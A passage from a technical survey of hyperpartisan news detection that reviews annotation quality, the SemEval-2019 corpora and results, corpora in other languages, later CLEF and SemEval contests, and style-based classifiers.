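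So the filter shows that the remaining contributors understood the instructions in much the same way as the two experts. This consistency is useful, since a label can hardly be more than a consistent application of a definition, but it doesn't make the experts right. Vincent and Mestre acknowledged that the gold set might be biased, and suggested recruiting more experts and scoring them too, so that an expert who kept departing from a clear consensus would lose influence. Two further checks would take little work. Researchers could report alpha only for the articles that the experts never saw, and they could draw up a second gold set with experts of different politics and see whether the same contributors pass.

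Lazaridou and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which needs no gold set. It starts from the majority answer for each article and estimates how often each annotator gives each kind of wrong answer. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to annotators who seem competent, and repeats both steps until the results settle. No expert has a privileged vote, but if most of the annotators share a bias, the algorithm will treat their biased answers as correct.

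### How expertise and politics change the labels

Lazaridou and colleagues compared eight journalists with about 80 crowd workers. The journalists gave 1,154 articles two-way labels and had to highlight at least one passage that justified each label. The crowd workers rated 2,993 articles from 1 to 5, some in the original Figure Eight task and the rest in a later one on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.59 among the journalists and 0.66 among the later crowd workers. The crowd's alpha was higher only because it counted near misses on the five-point scale as partial agreement, which isn't possible with two-way labels. Without that partial credit, it falls to 0.44.

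When the researchers reduced all the ratings to "biased" or "unbiased", two journalists agreed 65% of the time on average, as did two crowd workers, while a journalist and a crowd worker agreed 74% of the time. These differences probably mean little, because agreement varied widely from person to person, with standard deviations of 15 to 20 points in all three comparisons. The journalists' labels produced a more precise classifier than the crowd's, from fewer than half as many articles. *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021), which concerns bias in single sentences, also reports that expert labels captured bias better than crowdsourced ones.

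Clearer instructions may matter as much as expertise. Lazaridou and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.21 for the original Figure Eight ratings without the filter. (Vincent and Mestre had reported 0.078 for what should be much the same ratings, and neither paper explains the difference.) The researchers kept improving the instructions between tasks. They learned that they had to tell annotators to judge the reporter's own words and not the ugly words or events being reported, a distinction illustrated by the rally report in the previous section. The later crowd reached 0.66 without a gold set, but the platform and the workers had changed too, so the improvement can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

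There is less evidence on how annotators' politics affect their ratings. Bhuiyan and colleagues had 49 journalism students, 26 freelancers from the platform Upwork, three climate scientists and three journalists rate the credibility of the same 50 articles on climate and the environment. Ratings from Republicans and independents were further from the experts' ratings than those from Democrats. The difference appeared among both students and freelancers and against both kinds of expert, but it was small. The researchers chose climate science because American opinion on it divides along party lines while the experts largely agree. On taxes or abortion, no group of experts could serve as the standard, so a gap between Republican and Democratic raters would not show which of them was wrong.

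About 48% of the Dutch newspaper readers' answers came from people on the left and 19% from people on the right. Yeh and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how often they called articles partisan. People who described themselves as extreme right did so less often, but they gave only 0.14% of the answers, too few to support any conclusion.

Bhuiyan and colleagues also found that experts disagree because they use different criteria. Journalists agreed well among themselves (alpha 0.83), as did scientists (alpha 0.75), but the scientists looked mainly at an article's evidence and accuracy, and the journalists at the publication's reputation. This is a problem for anyone who pays journalists for by-article labels, because if a journalist marks an article down for where it appeared, the label is partly a by-publisher label. Vincent and Mestre told contributors to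 ignore the name of the site, but sent them to the live page, where the name was visible. Showing only the text would prevent this, but annotators might then mistake satire for news.

The number of annotators also matters. Bhuiyan and colleagues had to average about 15 crowd ratings to reach a correlation of nearly 0.9 with the journalists' ratings. The correlation with the scientists' ratings reached only about 0.7, and increasing the number of raters from 15 to 25 did not raise it. Averaging more ratings cancels out individual quirks but not a difference in criteria between the crowd and the experts. The shared task's corpus had three annotators per article.

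### The two SemEval-2019 corpora

For the by-article corpus, Kiesel and colleagues collected political news from active hyperpartisan and mainstream sites, and cited Vincent and Mestre's procedure for the labelling. The corpus contains 1,273 articles, so it can't be just the pilot data, which had about 1,000. The printed scale also differs from the published instructions, which were about bias. It runs from "No hyperpartisan content" to "Extreme hyperpartisan content", with "Not Sure" in the middle.

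The organisers removed articles with low agreement and those whose combined rating was "not sure". They then labelled an article hyperpartisan if its average rating was 4 or 5, and not hyperpartisan if it was 1 or 2. If contributors followed the original instructions, the hyperpartisan label also covers articles that are clearly biased but not extreme. Alpha for the final corpus was 0.5, which is modest given that the most disputed articles had been removed.

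The organisers published 645 articles for training and kept 628 for the test. According to the README file in the public record, *Data for PAN at SemEval 2019 Task 4*, 238 of the training articles (37%) were hyperpartisan and 407 were not. Half of the test articles were hyperpartisan, so a program that learned from the training set how common such articles are would have flagged too few in the test. No outlet appeared in both sets. *Embedding-Based Approaches to Hyperpartisan News Detection* (2025) reports that the training articles range in length from 19 to 6,470 words and punctuation marks, with an average of 666.

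The test set was secret during the competition, and teams had to submit their software to be run on it. The 13 December version of *Data for PAN at SemEval 2019 Task 4* (2021) includes the test data, so for recent scores, unlike those from 2019, there is no guarantee that the developers hadn't seen the test articles.

Removing disputed articles makes every later score look better. Suppose a program is right about 82% of clear articles, as the winner of the shared task was, and about 55% of disputed ones, and that a third of real articles are disputed, as in the pilot. Its accuracy on real news would then be 73%. The true gap could be smaller or larger, because the 55% is invented and Kiesel and colleagues don't report how many articles they removed. A platform can't remove disputed articles, so its program must either flag each one or let it pass, and their publishers are the most likely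 to complain.

Removing disputed articles may also change the mix of hyperpartisan articles left in the corpus. Annotators will readily agree about a text full of insults. They are more likely to disagree about a calm article that leaves out the other side's main argument, because they have to know the argument to notice that it is missing. A corpus without disputed articles therefore probably has too many insulting articles and too few that are partisan by omission, and a program trained on it will learn to detect insults. Lazaridou and colleagues' test set has this weakness to a greater degree. Journalists and crowd gave the same verdict on all 237 of its articles, which helps to explain the high precision they reported.

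For the by-publisher corpus, Kiesel and colleagues combined two lists of several hundred outlets each, one published by BuzzFeed News in 2017 and the other from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources by political bias. They dropped the nine outlets on which the two lists disagreed, as well as outlets that neither published mainly political news nor had a separate politics section. For each of the remaining 383, they wrote a program to extract the text of articles from its web pages. They then discarded articles that had fewer than 40 words, were not in English or had obvious encoding errors.

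The resulting corpus had 600,000 articles for training, 150,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing, with no outlet in more than one part. Half of the articles came from hyperpartisan outlets, split equally between left and right. An early trial version of 200,000 articles had duplicates and garbled characters, which Kiesel and colleagues acknowledged and promised to fix. The reported number of outlets is uncertain, because Lazaridou and colleagues counted 1,194 newspapers in the public part and did not explain the difference.

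The two lists almost always agreed, but this gives confidence only in their ratings of outlets. Even if both lists were right about every outlet, the labels would still be wrong for thousands of articles. BuzzFeed's journalists had also set out to list partisan websites, and a website can be partisan without being hyperpartisan.

Lyu and colleagues found another weakness when they tried to use the by-article corpus for headlines. Most of its articles date from 2016 to 2018, and a program trained on the headlines from two of those years did poorly on the third. They attributed this to changes in language, but differences in the mix of labels between years may be just as important. The accuracy, precision and recall they report for 2017 are consistent only if nearly 90% of that year's articles were hyperpartisan. If so, an article's date is a strong clue to its label. One team in the shared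 task used the publication date this way, and it helped a little.

### Other corpora in English

The BuzzFeed-Webis corpus contains 1,627 articles that Potthast and colleagues recovered from one week of the 2016 election campaign. Its articles count as hyperpartisan if they came from one of six hyperpartisan outlets, so the labels rest on decisions about nine outlets. Journalists also checked every article, but they rated whether it was true, not whether it was hyperpartisan. The corpus is therefore easy to mistake for one labelled article by article, and Lyu and colleagues describe its articles as manually labelled.

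The corpus is also uneven. The three right-wing outlets supplied 545 articles and the three left-wing ones 256, because the outlets publish at different rates, according to Webis, the research group that distributes the corpus. Potthast and colleagues counted an average of 692 words in the mainstream articles and about 400 in the hyperpartisan ones. A program could therefore use length to help identify hyperpartisan articles, even though length has nothing to do with one-sidedness. The corpus is still valuable for studying how hyperpartisanship relates to falsehood, since few others include professional journalists' ratings of truthfulness.

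Lyu and colleagues built their headline corpus with active learning, which saves annotators' time by using a model to choose most of the examples they label. They collected 1.8 million headlines that nine American outlets published between January 2014 and September 2022. Hyperpartisan headlines were rare, and a random sample would have contained few of them, so they trained a model on the SemEval articles and used it to score 2,000 random headlines. Three annotators then labelled a batch of 500, made up of the 450 that the model rated most likely to be hyperpartisan, spread over the years, and 50 picked at random. The researchers retrained the model on the new labels and repeated the process, for four rounds in total. Another 200 headlines for validation brought the number labelled by hand to 2,200.

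Agreement was 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. About 41% of the hand-labelled headlines are hyperpartisan, but that share reflects how the researchers chose them, not how common such headlines are. The final model marked about 15% of the full collection as hyperpartisan. The researchers present the model's 1.8 million classifications as machine-made labels, but they are a classifier's flags, and a new classifier trained on them would reproduce the old one's mistakes. The corpus uses the broader definition discussed earlier, which includes headlines about partisan conflict.

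Many other corpora take their labels from AllSides, a company that publishes roundups with versions of each story from the left, the centre and the right. For *Qbias*, Haak and Schaer (2023) collected 21,747 articles from these roundups, dated June 2012 to November 2022, of which AllSides had tagged 10,273 as left, 7,222 as right and 4,252 as centre. They write that four experts tagged every article for the partisanship it expresses, while other researchers have given articles AllSides' rating of their outlet.

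Either way, the tags record political side, not degree of partisanship, like the left-to-right scales discussed earlier. Treating "left" and "right" as hyperpartisan and "centre" as not hyperpartisan would label 80% of *Qbias* hyperpartisan. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* uses *Qbias* properly, as a test of political bias, and takes its hyperpartisan articles from the SemEval corpus.

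### Corpora in other languages

Maggini and colleagues list 38 datasets in their review. Thirty are in English, and 29 of those cover American media. They describe the labels of only seven datasets as manual or crowdsourced. Most of the others use ratings from AllSides, Media Bias/Fact Check or BuzzFeed, or have no stated labels. They also note that no dataset separates hyperpartisan news from news that is merely partisan, the distinction a platform would most need.

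DpgMedia2019 is one of the few non-English corpora with both kinds of label. It has 103,812 articles with outlet labels, published from 2017 to 2019, and 766 (776 in the abstract) with labels from readers. The question and the five-point scale came from the Factmata team, but the Dutch researchers counted a 3, "somewhat biased", as partisan. Kiesel and colleagues left out articles rated "not sure", so the same article could be partisan in the Dutch corpus and missing from the American one.

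Agreement among the Dutch readers was very low, with an alpha of 0.14 before filtering and 0.18 after. Yeh and colleagues had no gold articles to check against, so they judged annotators by whether they had written a meaningful answer when asked whom an article favoured or opposed. The survey gave readers only a short definition of bias to avoid burdening them, and the researchers name this as one reason for the low agreement.

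*You Are What You Read* (Trivedi, Mahor and colleagues, November 2026) released 448 Hindi political articles from four large outlets: Aaj Tak, Live Hindustan, Dainik Bhaskar and Jagran. Fourteen annotators decided whether each article was biased and, if so, whether it showed selection bias, framing bias, omission or clickbait. They also wrote a short explanation, which most other corpora lack, so researchers can see whether two annotators objected to the same thing. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for whether an article was biased and 0.79 for omission, which might be expected to be the hardest type to agree on. Both figures are far above those for the Dutch and American corpora. The paper describes the annotators as experts, and training may account for much of the difference. Like most non-English corpora, this one measures bias rather than hyperpartisanship.

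Earlier Indian corpora have labels for bias towards or against political parties. Four native speakers marked each of 1,329 Telugu articles as biased towards one of five parties or towards none. In another corpus, 1,388 Hindi articles are labelled as for, neutral towards or against the ruling party. Such labels suit a country with many parties better than a left-right scale does, but they don't record how extreme an article is. The Spanish and Brazilian corpora in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* have labels for fake news rather than hyperpartisan news. A team that wants to detect hyperpartisan news in Spanish, Portuguese or Hindi will almost certainly have to label its own articles.

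### Choosing a corpus

The SemEval by-article corpus is still the best starting point in English. It is public, people judged its articles one by one, and most published scores are based on it. The by-publisher corpus is useful for teaching a program vocabulary from a large amount of political news, but its labels shouldn't be used to judge whether a classifier works.

Neither corpus can show how a classifier will perform on a particular platform's articles today. The platform has to label a few hundred of its own articles, chosen at random, to find that out. At the $3 per judgment that Bhuiyan and colleagues paid, five judgments on each of 500 articles would cost $7,500. The platform should keep the articles that annotators disagree on and record every annotator's rating, so that it can later see how the classifier treats those articles.

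| Corpus | Articles | Language | Dates | Source of labels | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval by-article | 1,273 | English | Mostly 2016–2018 | Three annotators per article | Disputed articles removed |
| SemEval by-publisher | 754,000 | English | Not stated | Two lists of outlets | Wrong for plain reports on partisan sites and partisan pieces elsewhere |
| BuzzFeed-Webis | 1,627 | English | Seven days in September 2016 | Outlet; journalists rated only truthfulness | Nine outlets, one election |
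| Lazaridou and colleagues | 1,154 (journalists), 2,993 (crowd) | English | 2015–2018 | Journalists and crowd workers | Labels any bias; available only through Factmata |
| Lyu and colleagues | 2,200 headlines by hand, 1.8 million by machine | English | 2014–2022 | Three annotators, then a classifier | Counts reports of partisan conflict |
| *Qbias* | 21,747 | English | 2012–2022 | AllSides | Records side, not degree |
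| DpgMedia2019 | 103,812 by outlet, 766 by article | Dutch | 2017–2019 | Subscribers' politics; readers' ratings | Alpha of 0.18 |
| Trivedi and colleagues | 448 | Hindi | Not stated | 14 annotators | Small; labels bias, not hyperpartisanship |

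## What the shared tasks established

The 2019 SemEval contest tested more hyperpartisan news classifiers on the same articles than any other contest has. People downloaded its data about 1,000 times, and 322 teams registered. Of these, 184 set up a machine for the test and 42, from more than twenty countries, submitted a program that ran successfully. The teams named themselves after fictional journalists and newspapers, so the ranking includes names such as Clark Kent and Kermit the Frog. Later contests have covered related tasks, such as detecting whether an article leans left or right, but none seems to have repeated the original one.

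### Running the programs on hidden articles

In an ordinary shared task, the organisers send out unlabelled test articles and the teams send back predictions. Kiesel and colleagues asked teams to submit their software instead, because they knew of contests in which participants had studied test data that they were only supposed to run their software on. Each team installed its program on a virtual machine, a simulated computer hosted by an evaluation platform called TIRA. For each run, TIRA disconnected the machine from the internet, copied it and gave only the copy access to the test articles. It then saved the program's decisions and destroyed the copy. *Team Bertha von Suttner at SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Jiang, Petrak and colleagues, 2019), the winners' paper, gives the limit as three runs per team.

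Under these rules, a team couldn't label the test articles by hand or keep adjusting its program until it did well on them. The training and test articles also came from different outlets, so a program gained nothing by recognising outlets it had seen in training. Because TIRA kept a working copy of every program, researchers can run the 2019 entries on newer articles.

### One article between first and second place

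Accuracy ranged from 0.462 to 0.822, with a median of about 0.72. The lowest score is worse than guessing, and all of that entry's figures match those of the organisers' baseline program to three decimals, so the entry may have been that baseline. The top five teams scored between 0.803 and 0.822. On the 628 test articles, the first-placed team classified one more article correctly than the second and 12 more than the fifth. These differences are too small to show which program was better.

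Accuracy also hides large differences in the kinds of mistakes the programs made. Half of the test articles, 314, were not hyperpartisan, so the number of ordinary articles that each program wrongly flagged follows from its published precision and recall:

| Team | Rank | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Ordinary articles wrongly flagged (of 314) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha von Suttner | 1 | 0.822 | 0.871 | 0.755 | 35 |
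| Vernon Fenwick | 2 | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.828 | 59 |
| Sally Smedley | 3 | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.787 | 53 |
| Tom Jumbo Grumbo | 4 | 0.806 | 0.858 | 0.732 | 38 |
| Dick Preston | 5 | 0.803 | 0.793 | 0.818 | 67 |
| Borat Sagdiyev | 6 | 0.791 | 0.883 | 0.672 | 28 |
| Brenda Starr | 36 | 0.575 | 0.542 | 0.971 | 258 |

The team Vernon Fenwick found 23 more hyperpartisan articles than the winner but wrongly flagged 24 more ordinary ones. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so the team scored only slightly lower. A newspaper whose articles were wrongly flagged might well prefer Borat Sagdiyev, which came sixth but made the fewest wrong flags of any team in the table. Kiesel and colleagues ranked by accuracy because they had filtering in mind, but an outlet can lose readers when a filter wrongly flags its articles.

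Seven of the top ten programs flagged too few articles as hyperpartisan, so their precision was higher than their recall. This was probably because hyperpartisan articles were rarer in the training set than in the test set. Srivastava, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Vernon-fenwick at SemEval-2019 Task 4*, corrected for this by giving each hyperpartisan training article more weight, and their program's precision and recall were nearly equal.

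### How the two leading programs worked

The winning team, from the University of Sheffield, had to deal with articles of very different lengths. The longest in the by-publisher corpus has 93,714 words and punctuation marks. A neural network that takes in an article word by word either becomes very slow or has to ignore most of a long text. Jiang and colleagues solved this by condensing each sentence into a single vector, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording. Their program works as follows:

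1. It treats the headline as the first sentence and splits the rest of the article into sentences. It keeps capitals and punctuation, replaces numbers with a placeholder, and reads up to 200 sentences of up to 200 words each.
2. ELMo, a language model that other researchers had already trained, produces three vectors for each word, and the program averages them. The vectors depend on the surrounding words, so "left" gets different numbers in "the left wants your money" and "she left the room".
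3. The program averages the word vectors in each sentence. The article is now a sequence of at most 200 sentence vectors.
4. A convolutional network moves small pattern detectors, called filters, along this sequence. Each filter covers between two and six consecutive sentences and gives a high value where they match a pattern it learned in training. There are 512 filters of each width.
5. For each filter, the program keeps only the highest value from anywhere in the article.
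6. A final layer combines these values into a score between 0 and 1.

The researchers trained ten versions of this network, each on a different nine-tenths of the 645 training articles, and tested each version on the remaining tenth. They kept the three best and averaged their output scores. With so few articles, versions of the same network can differ considerably, and averaging reduces some of this variation.

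Because step 5 keeps only the highest values, a burst of invective counts as much in a long article as in a short one. This suits articles that turn hyperpartisan only in the last few paragraphs, but it may work much less well for a long, careful report with one heated passage.

An earlier version of the program, which scored 0.766 on the hidden articles, used GloVe, a set of vectors in which each word has the same numbers wherever it appears. The improvement to 0.822 cannot be credited to ELMo alone, because the earlier version also read only the first 400 words and lacked a step that rescales the network's values during training. The fourth-placed team, which included the researchers behind the Dutch newspaper corpus, reached 0.806 with GloVe vectors and a support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier.

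Srivastava and colleagues, at Samsung's research institute in Bangalore, came second with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an article by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They designed many of the features by hand. One counts words from a list of biased terms, which earlier researchers had compiled from Wikipedia articles in disputes over neutrality. Others measure positive and negative language in the whole article and in each sentence, how subjective and how certain the writer sounds, and how often superlatives and comparatives occur. To these the team added a vector for the whole article from the Universal Sentence Encoder, another language model trained in advance. They tested several combinations on the hidden articles:

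| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Subjectivity and certainty | 58.8% |
| Positive and negative words in the whole article | 65.1% |
| Superlatives and comparatives | 65.8% |
| Words from the bias list | 68.6% |
| Positive and negative sentences | 68.6% |
| All hand-made features | 70.2% |
| All hand-made features and GloVe vectors | 78.3% |
| All hand-made features and Universal Sentence Encoder | 82.0% |

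The encoder's vector added almost 12 points. Srivastava and colleagues rightly conclude that hand-made features aren't enough by themselves. But the table has no result for the vector alone, so it doesn't show whether the hand-made features contributed much to the 82%.

### What simple methods reached

One team reached an accuracy of 0.704 using single words alone, and Saleh and colleagues reached 0.729 using short sequences of words and letters. The best neural network correctly classified only about 12 more articles in every hundred than the single-word program, so much of the information useful for classification is in the vocabulary.

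A program that used only sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the language is, reached an accuracy of 0.621. It found 86% of the hyperpartisan articles but also wrongly flagged 194 of the 314 ordinary ones. Much ordinary political news is negative, so a platform that treated an angry or gloomy tone as hyperpartisan would flag most of its legitimate reporting.

*Team Fernando-Pessa at SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Cruz, Rocha and colleagues, 2019) used nine simple features of style and the 50 most frequent words and word pairs, and scored 0.717. The most informative features were the number of sentences and the share of capital letters. Articles labelled hyperpartisan averaged 37.5 sentences and the others 20.4, whereas in the BuzzFeed-Webis corpus the hyperpartisan articles were much shorter than the mainstream ones. The difference in length therefore reflects how each corpus was put together,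 and a program that relied on it would make systematic mistakes on the other corpus. Cruz and colleagues were confident that their style features would work on new articles because such features don't go out of date as names like "Hillary" do, but the two corpora suggest they were too optimistic about at least the number of sentences.

More advanced technology did not guarantee a better result. Several teams used BERT, then a new language model. The team that applied it most directly scored 0.503, about the same as chance, while the Sally Smedley team combined it with other techniques and came third with 0.809. *Harvey Mudd College at SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Drissi, Sandoval Segura et al., 2019) reports scores with BERT of up to 85% on the articles the team had set aside for checking but only 77% on the hidden ones, so without the hidden test the paper might have reported only the higher figure.

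Methods have improved since. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* reports that RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, averaged 0.865 over five runs on the same 628 test articles, though these had been public for several years by then.

### Why the two rankings disagree

The contest also ranked teams on 4,000 articles labelled by publisher. The 28 teams that appear in both rankings finished in a very different order. Bertha von Suttner, first by article, came eighth by publisher with 0.643. Tintin, first by publisher with 0.706, came 27th by article with 0.656. Dick Preston came fifth by article and 27th of 28 by publisher.

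The gap for the winner is even larger than the official table shows. The table lists each team's best run, and the Sheffield team's 0.643 came from its earlier GloVe version. Jiang and colleagues report that the version that won the main contest scored only 0.595 on the by-publisher test, which would have put it 18th.

The likely cause is the labelling errors that Kiesel and colleagues pointed to, which affect plain reports from partisan sites and hyperpartisan pieces from other sites. The by-publisher test contains such errors too, so a low score on it may be due to wrong labels rather than the program.

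Jiang and colleagues called any use of the by-publisher corpus harmful. One of their networks, trained on 100,000 by-publisher articles, scored only 0.564 on the by-article training data. After they retrained its last layer on by-article labels, it scored 0.819, almost the same as a comparable network trained without the by-publisher articles (0.818). This suggests that the by-publisher training was of no use to the retrained network but did it no harm.

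By-publisher labels contain some information about hyperpartisanship. According to Kiesel and colleagues, Saleh and colleagues trained only on these labels, and so did the team called Joseph Rouletabille, which scored 0.725 by article and came second by publisher. The text of the articles is useful even without the labels. Drissi and colleagues trained BERT on the text of the 600,000 training articles to adapt it to political news, and this improved their accuracy on the by-article corpus. Neither the by-publisher labels nor the text made up for the lack of more by-article labels.

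*Tintin at SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Bestgen, 2019) shows that a classifier trained on by-publisher labels can learn words specific to particular websites. Tintin's program considered only which words occurred in an article. Bestgen examined the 200 most influential words. The top one was "globalpost", a strong sign of a non-hyperpartisan outlet. It occurred in 10,506 articles from such outlets, 99.7% of them from pri.org. "Via" counted as a sign of hyperpartisanship, partly because all 976 articles from one site invited readers to subscribe "via email".

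Other influential words made more sense. "Leftists" and "hell" both pointed towards hyperpartisan outlets and occurred in articles from more than 70 of them. Such words presumably explain Tintin's first place, since "globalpost" can't help much with outlets missing from the training data. Bestgen had doubted from the start that by-publisher labels could train a program to classify single articles, and built Tintin for the second ranking. He suggests that a fairer test of by-publisher classification would be to have a program classify each outlet from several of its articles.

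### Combining the programs

After the main contest, Kiesel and colleagues tried combining the programs' decisions. They divided the test articles into two parts, with no outlet in both, and used two-thirds to work out how to combine the decisions and one-third to test the result. They also invited teams to submit their own methods. The published scores correspond to a test part of 208 articles, half of them hyperpartisan:

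| Method | Accuracy | Hyperpartisan articles found (of 104) | Ordinary articles wrongly flagged (of 104) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha von Suttner alone | 0.851 | 82 | 9 |
| Decision tree using five programs | 0.880 | 87 | 8 |
| Majority vote of all 42 | 0.885 | 91 | 11 |
| Vote weighted by each program's precision | 0.899 | 93 | 10 |
| Random forest using all 42 | 0.899 | 94 | 11 |

Cruz and colleagues submitted a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. The majority vote scored 88.5%, about three points above the contest winner's 85.1% on the same 208 articles. This is a fairer comparison than the one Cruz and colleagues make with the winner's 82.2%, which gives an advantage of about six points.

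Combining programs improves accuracy when they make different mistakes. If three programs each classified 80% of articles correctly and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The 42 programs averaged 69%, and if their mistakes had been unrelated, their vote would have been right about 99% of the time. It was right 88.5% of the time, so the programs often misclassified the same articles. Some of the 24 articles that the vote got wrong may be hard to judge from their wording, and some may be mislabelled.

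Nearly all of the improvement came from finding more hyperpartisan articles. The random forest found 12 more than the winner but wrongly flagged two more ordinary ones. Only the decision tree reduced the number of wrong flags, by one. For a platform worried mainly about harming legitimate outlets, the 89.9% is a smaller advance than it looks. The decision tree would also be the easiest to run, because it needs only five of the 42 programs, all from the top ten. Cruz and colleagues found no clear rule for choosing programs. A vote of the 12 most accurate programs did best, but accuracy rose and fell irregularly as they removed the weaker ones.

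### The call for explanations

Kiesel and colleagues considered accuracy above 80% good enough to "take the next step" and demand explanations that people can understand. They saw filtering as the most obvious use, but it risked unwarranted censorship, so they argued that detectors should "not only reach a high accuracy, but also reveal their reasoning". Among the competitors, Cruz and colleagues also warned that any automatic system risks unintended censorship, and avoided neural networks for that reason. Drissi and colleagues, who used one, acknowledged that users may reasonably want to know why an article was flagged.

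The contest rewarded only accuracy, which conflicted with the goal of making decisions explainable. Cruz and colleagues' program can show which features led to each decision, but it scored ten points below the winner. Srivastava and colleagues' program can be partly explained, since an editor could see that an article contains many words from the bias list. But its last 12 points of accuracy come from the encoder's 512 numbers, which a person can't interpret. The random forest is even harder to explain because it bases its decisions on the votes of 42 other programs.

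Even a readable explanation may not satisfy the publisher of a flagged article. For some decisions by Cruz and colleagues' program, an accurate explanation would be "The article has 40 sentences and mentions Trump six times." The publisher could reasonably complain, because neither fact makes an article one-sided. Such explanations are still valuable because they let people see that the program is using the wrong evidence.

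### Later contests on political slant

The closest successor was Task 3 of CheckThat! 2023, a group of contests at the European evaluation forum CLEF. *Overview of the CLEF-2023 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Political Bias* (Da San Martino, Alam and colleagues, 2023) describes its two challenges. In the first, programs classified single articles as left, centre or right. The organisers collected 55,272 articles from late 2022 and early 2023, with labels from AllSides, and kept 5,198 for the test. In the second, programs classified whole outlets from samples of about eight articles each. The data covered 1,023 outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, 102 of them in the test.

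The organisers scored the programs by mean absolute error, where lower is better. Calling a left-leaning article "centre" adds 1 to the error, calling it "right" adds 2, and the score is the average over all test articles. This makes sense for a left-to-right scale, but it favours caution, because the answer "centre" can never be wrong by more than 1. The mix of labels in the test data makes it possible to calculate what two trivial strategies would have scored:

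| Entry | Error on articles | Error on outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing (calculated) | 0.874 | 0.905 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.877 | 0.902 |
| Awakened | 0.752 | 0.765 |
| KUCST | 0.736 | |
| TOBB ETU | 0.646 | |
| Always answering "centre" (calculated) | 0.623 | 0.716 |
| Accenture | 0.473 | 0.549 |
| Frank (unofficial) | 0.270 | 0.320 |

Da San Martino and colleagues note that every team beat the baseline, which did no better than random guessing. Of the official entries, only Accenture's did better than a program that always answers "centre". Accenture fine-tuned RoBERTa after translating articles from the rarer categories into another language and back to get more training examples. TOBB ETU prompted ChatGPT, with and without examples. The strongest entry, Frank, used weighted word counts and decision trees, but a formatting error in its file kept it out of the official ranking.

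The weak results partly reflect a difference in political leaning between the training and test articles. The share of right-leaning articles fell from 39% in the training set to 13% in the test set, while the share of left-leaning articles rose from 27% to 50%. A program that had learned to predict many right-leaning articles would have done worse on the test set as a result.

The safeguards were also weaker than in 2019. Teams received the test articles without labels and could submit predictions as many times as they liked, with the last submission counting. The organisers don't report separating training and test articles by outlet in the article challenge. If the same outlets appeared in both sets, a classifier using word counts could have scored well by identifying the outlet, which might help explain Frank's result.

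The contest also drew few competitors. Of the 37 teams that took part in CheckThat! that year, only four entered the official ranking for articles and two entered the ranking for outlets (Barrón-Cedeño, Alam and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of the CLEF-2023 checkthat! lab on checkworthiness, subjectivity, political bias, factuality*). Even a perfect score would have been little evidence that a system could detect hyperpartisan news, because a fair, mildly conservative report and a furious right-wing attack both count as "right".

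More recent contests have moved further from hyperpartisan news. POLAR, a 2026 SemEval task, covered polarized attitudes in online discussion across many languages and cultures. *Findings of the Shared Task Multilingual Bias and Propaganda Annotation*, by Muthusamy Chinnan, Chakravarthi and colleagues, reports on a contest to label bias and propaganda in English and Tamil comments on subjects such as gender policy in the United States and language policy in India. Comments don't have to resemble news. A program trained on them might recognise the insults in a hyperpartisan article, but it would not have been trained on one-sided stories written in a reporter's calm tone.

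### What the contests could not test

The 2019 contest is good evidence that a program can recognise clear cases of hyperpartisan news from outlets that were not in its training data, and classify about four in five articles correctly when half are hyperpartisan. The organisers had removed the disputed articles, and real news streams contain a far smaller share of hyperpartisan articles, so a platform should expect worse results.

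The rankings also do not include results for individual outlets. The winner's 35 wrong flags could have been spread over many outlets or concentrated on two or three. If they were concentrated, a program with an excellent overall score could wrongly flag a large share of one outlet's articles. Bestgen found a sign that accuracy does vary this much between outlets. When Kiesel and colleagues divided the by-publisher test articles into two parts for their combination experiment, the accuracy of a simple majority vote differed by more than 23 percentage points between the parts. A majority vote is not trained on either part, so the most likely reason is that one part happened to contain outlets that were much easier to classify.

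The rankings also don't give separate error rates for left-wing and right-wing articles. Kiesel and colleagues balanced the two sides when they divided the articles, so they must have had the information needed to calculate these rates. A program that wrongly flagged conservative outlets twice as often as liberal ones could have won without anybody noticing the disparity, and a platform that adopted it would soon face accusations of political bias that it couldn't answer.

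The articles' age is another problem. In the articles that Cruz and colleagues analysed, the word "trump" occurred more than twice as often in the hyperpartisan ones as in the others, a difference that depends on who is in the news. To measure how much accuracy the 2019 programs have lost, researchers could run the copies stored at TIRA on several hundred newly labelled articles and report the errors by outlet and political side.

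## Building the classifier: writing style, fine-tuned models and prompted models

A hyperpartisan news classifier can use simple counts of words and punctuation, or it can use a large language model. Builders who choose a language model can fine-tune it, by training it further on labelled articles, or prompt it, by giving it written instructions and asking for a verdict. The choice affects accuracy, how many labelled articles the builders need, and what they can tell a publisher whose article the classifier flags.

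### Counting features of style

Vocabulary goes out of date as the news changes, so Potthast and colleagues built their classifier on features of style. For each article, the program measured:

- sequences of up to three characters, parts of speech or very common words such as "the" and "of"
- how often the article used words from dictionaries that group words by meaning
- ten readability scores
- the share of words in quotation marks, the share of links that led to other sites, and the number and average length of paragraphs.

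The researchers dropped rare features, such as any word that occurred in fewer than 2.5% of the articles, because a program can easily memorise them. They also tested the program only on outlets that were absent from its training data, so that it could not score well by learning the habits of particular outlets. They sorted their nine outlets into three groups, each with one left-wing, one right-wing and one mainstream outlet. The program trained on two groups and classified the articles in the third, and the researchers rotated the groups until each had served as the test.

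| Features used | Accuracy | F1 for hyperpartisan articles |
|---|---|---|
| All style features | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary vocabulary | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Only quotations, links and paragraphs | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| None (flag every article) | 0.49 | 0.66 |

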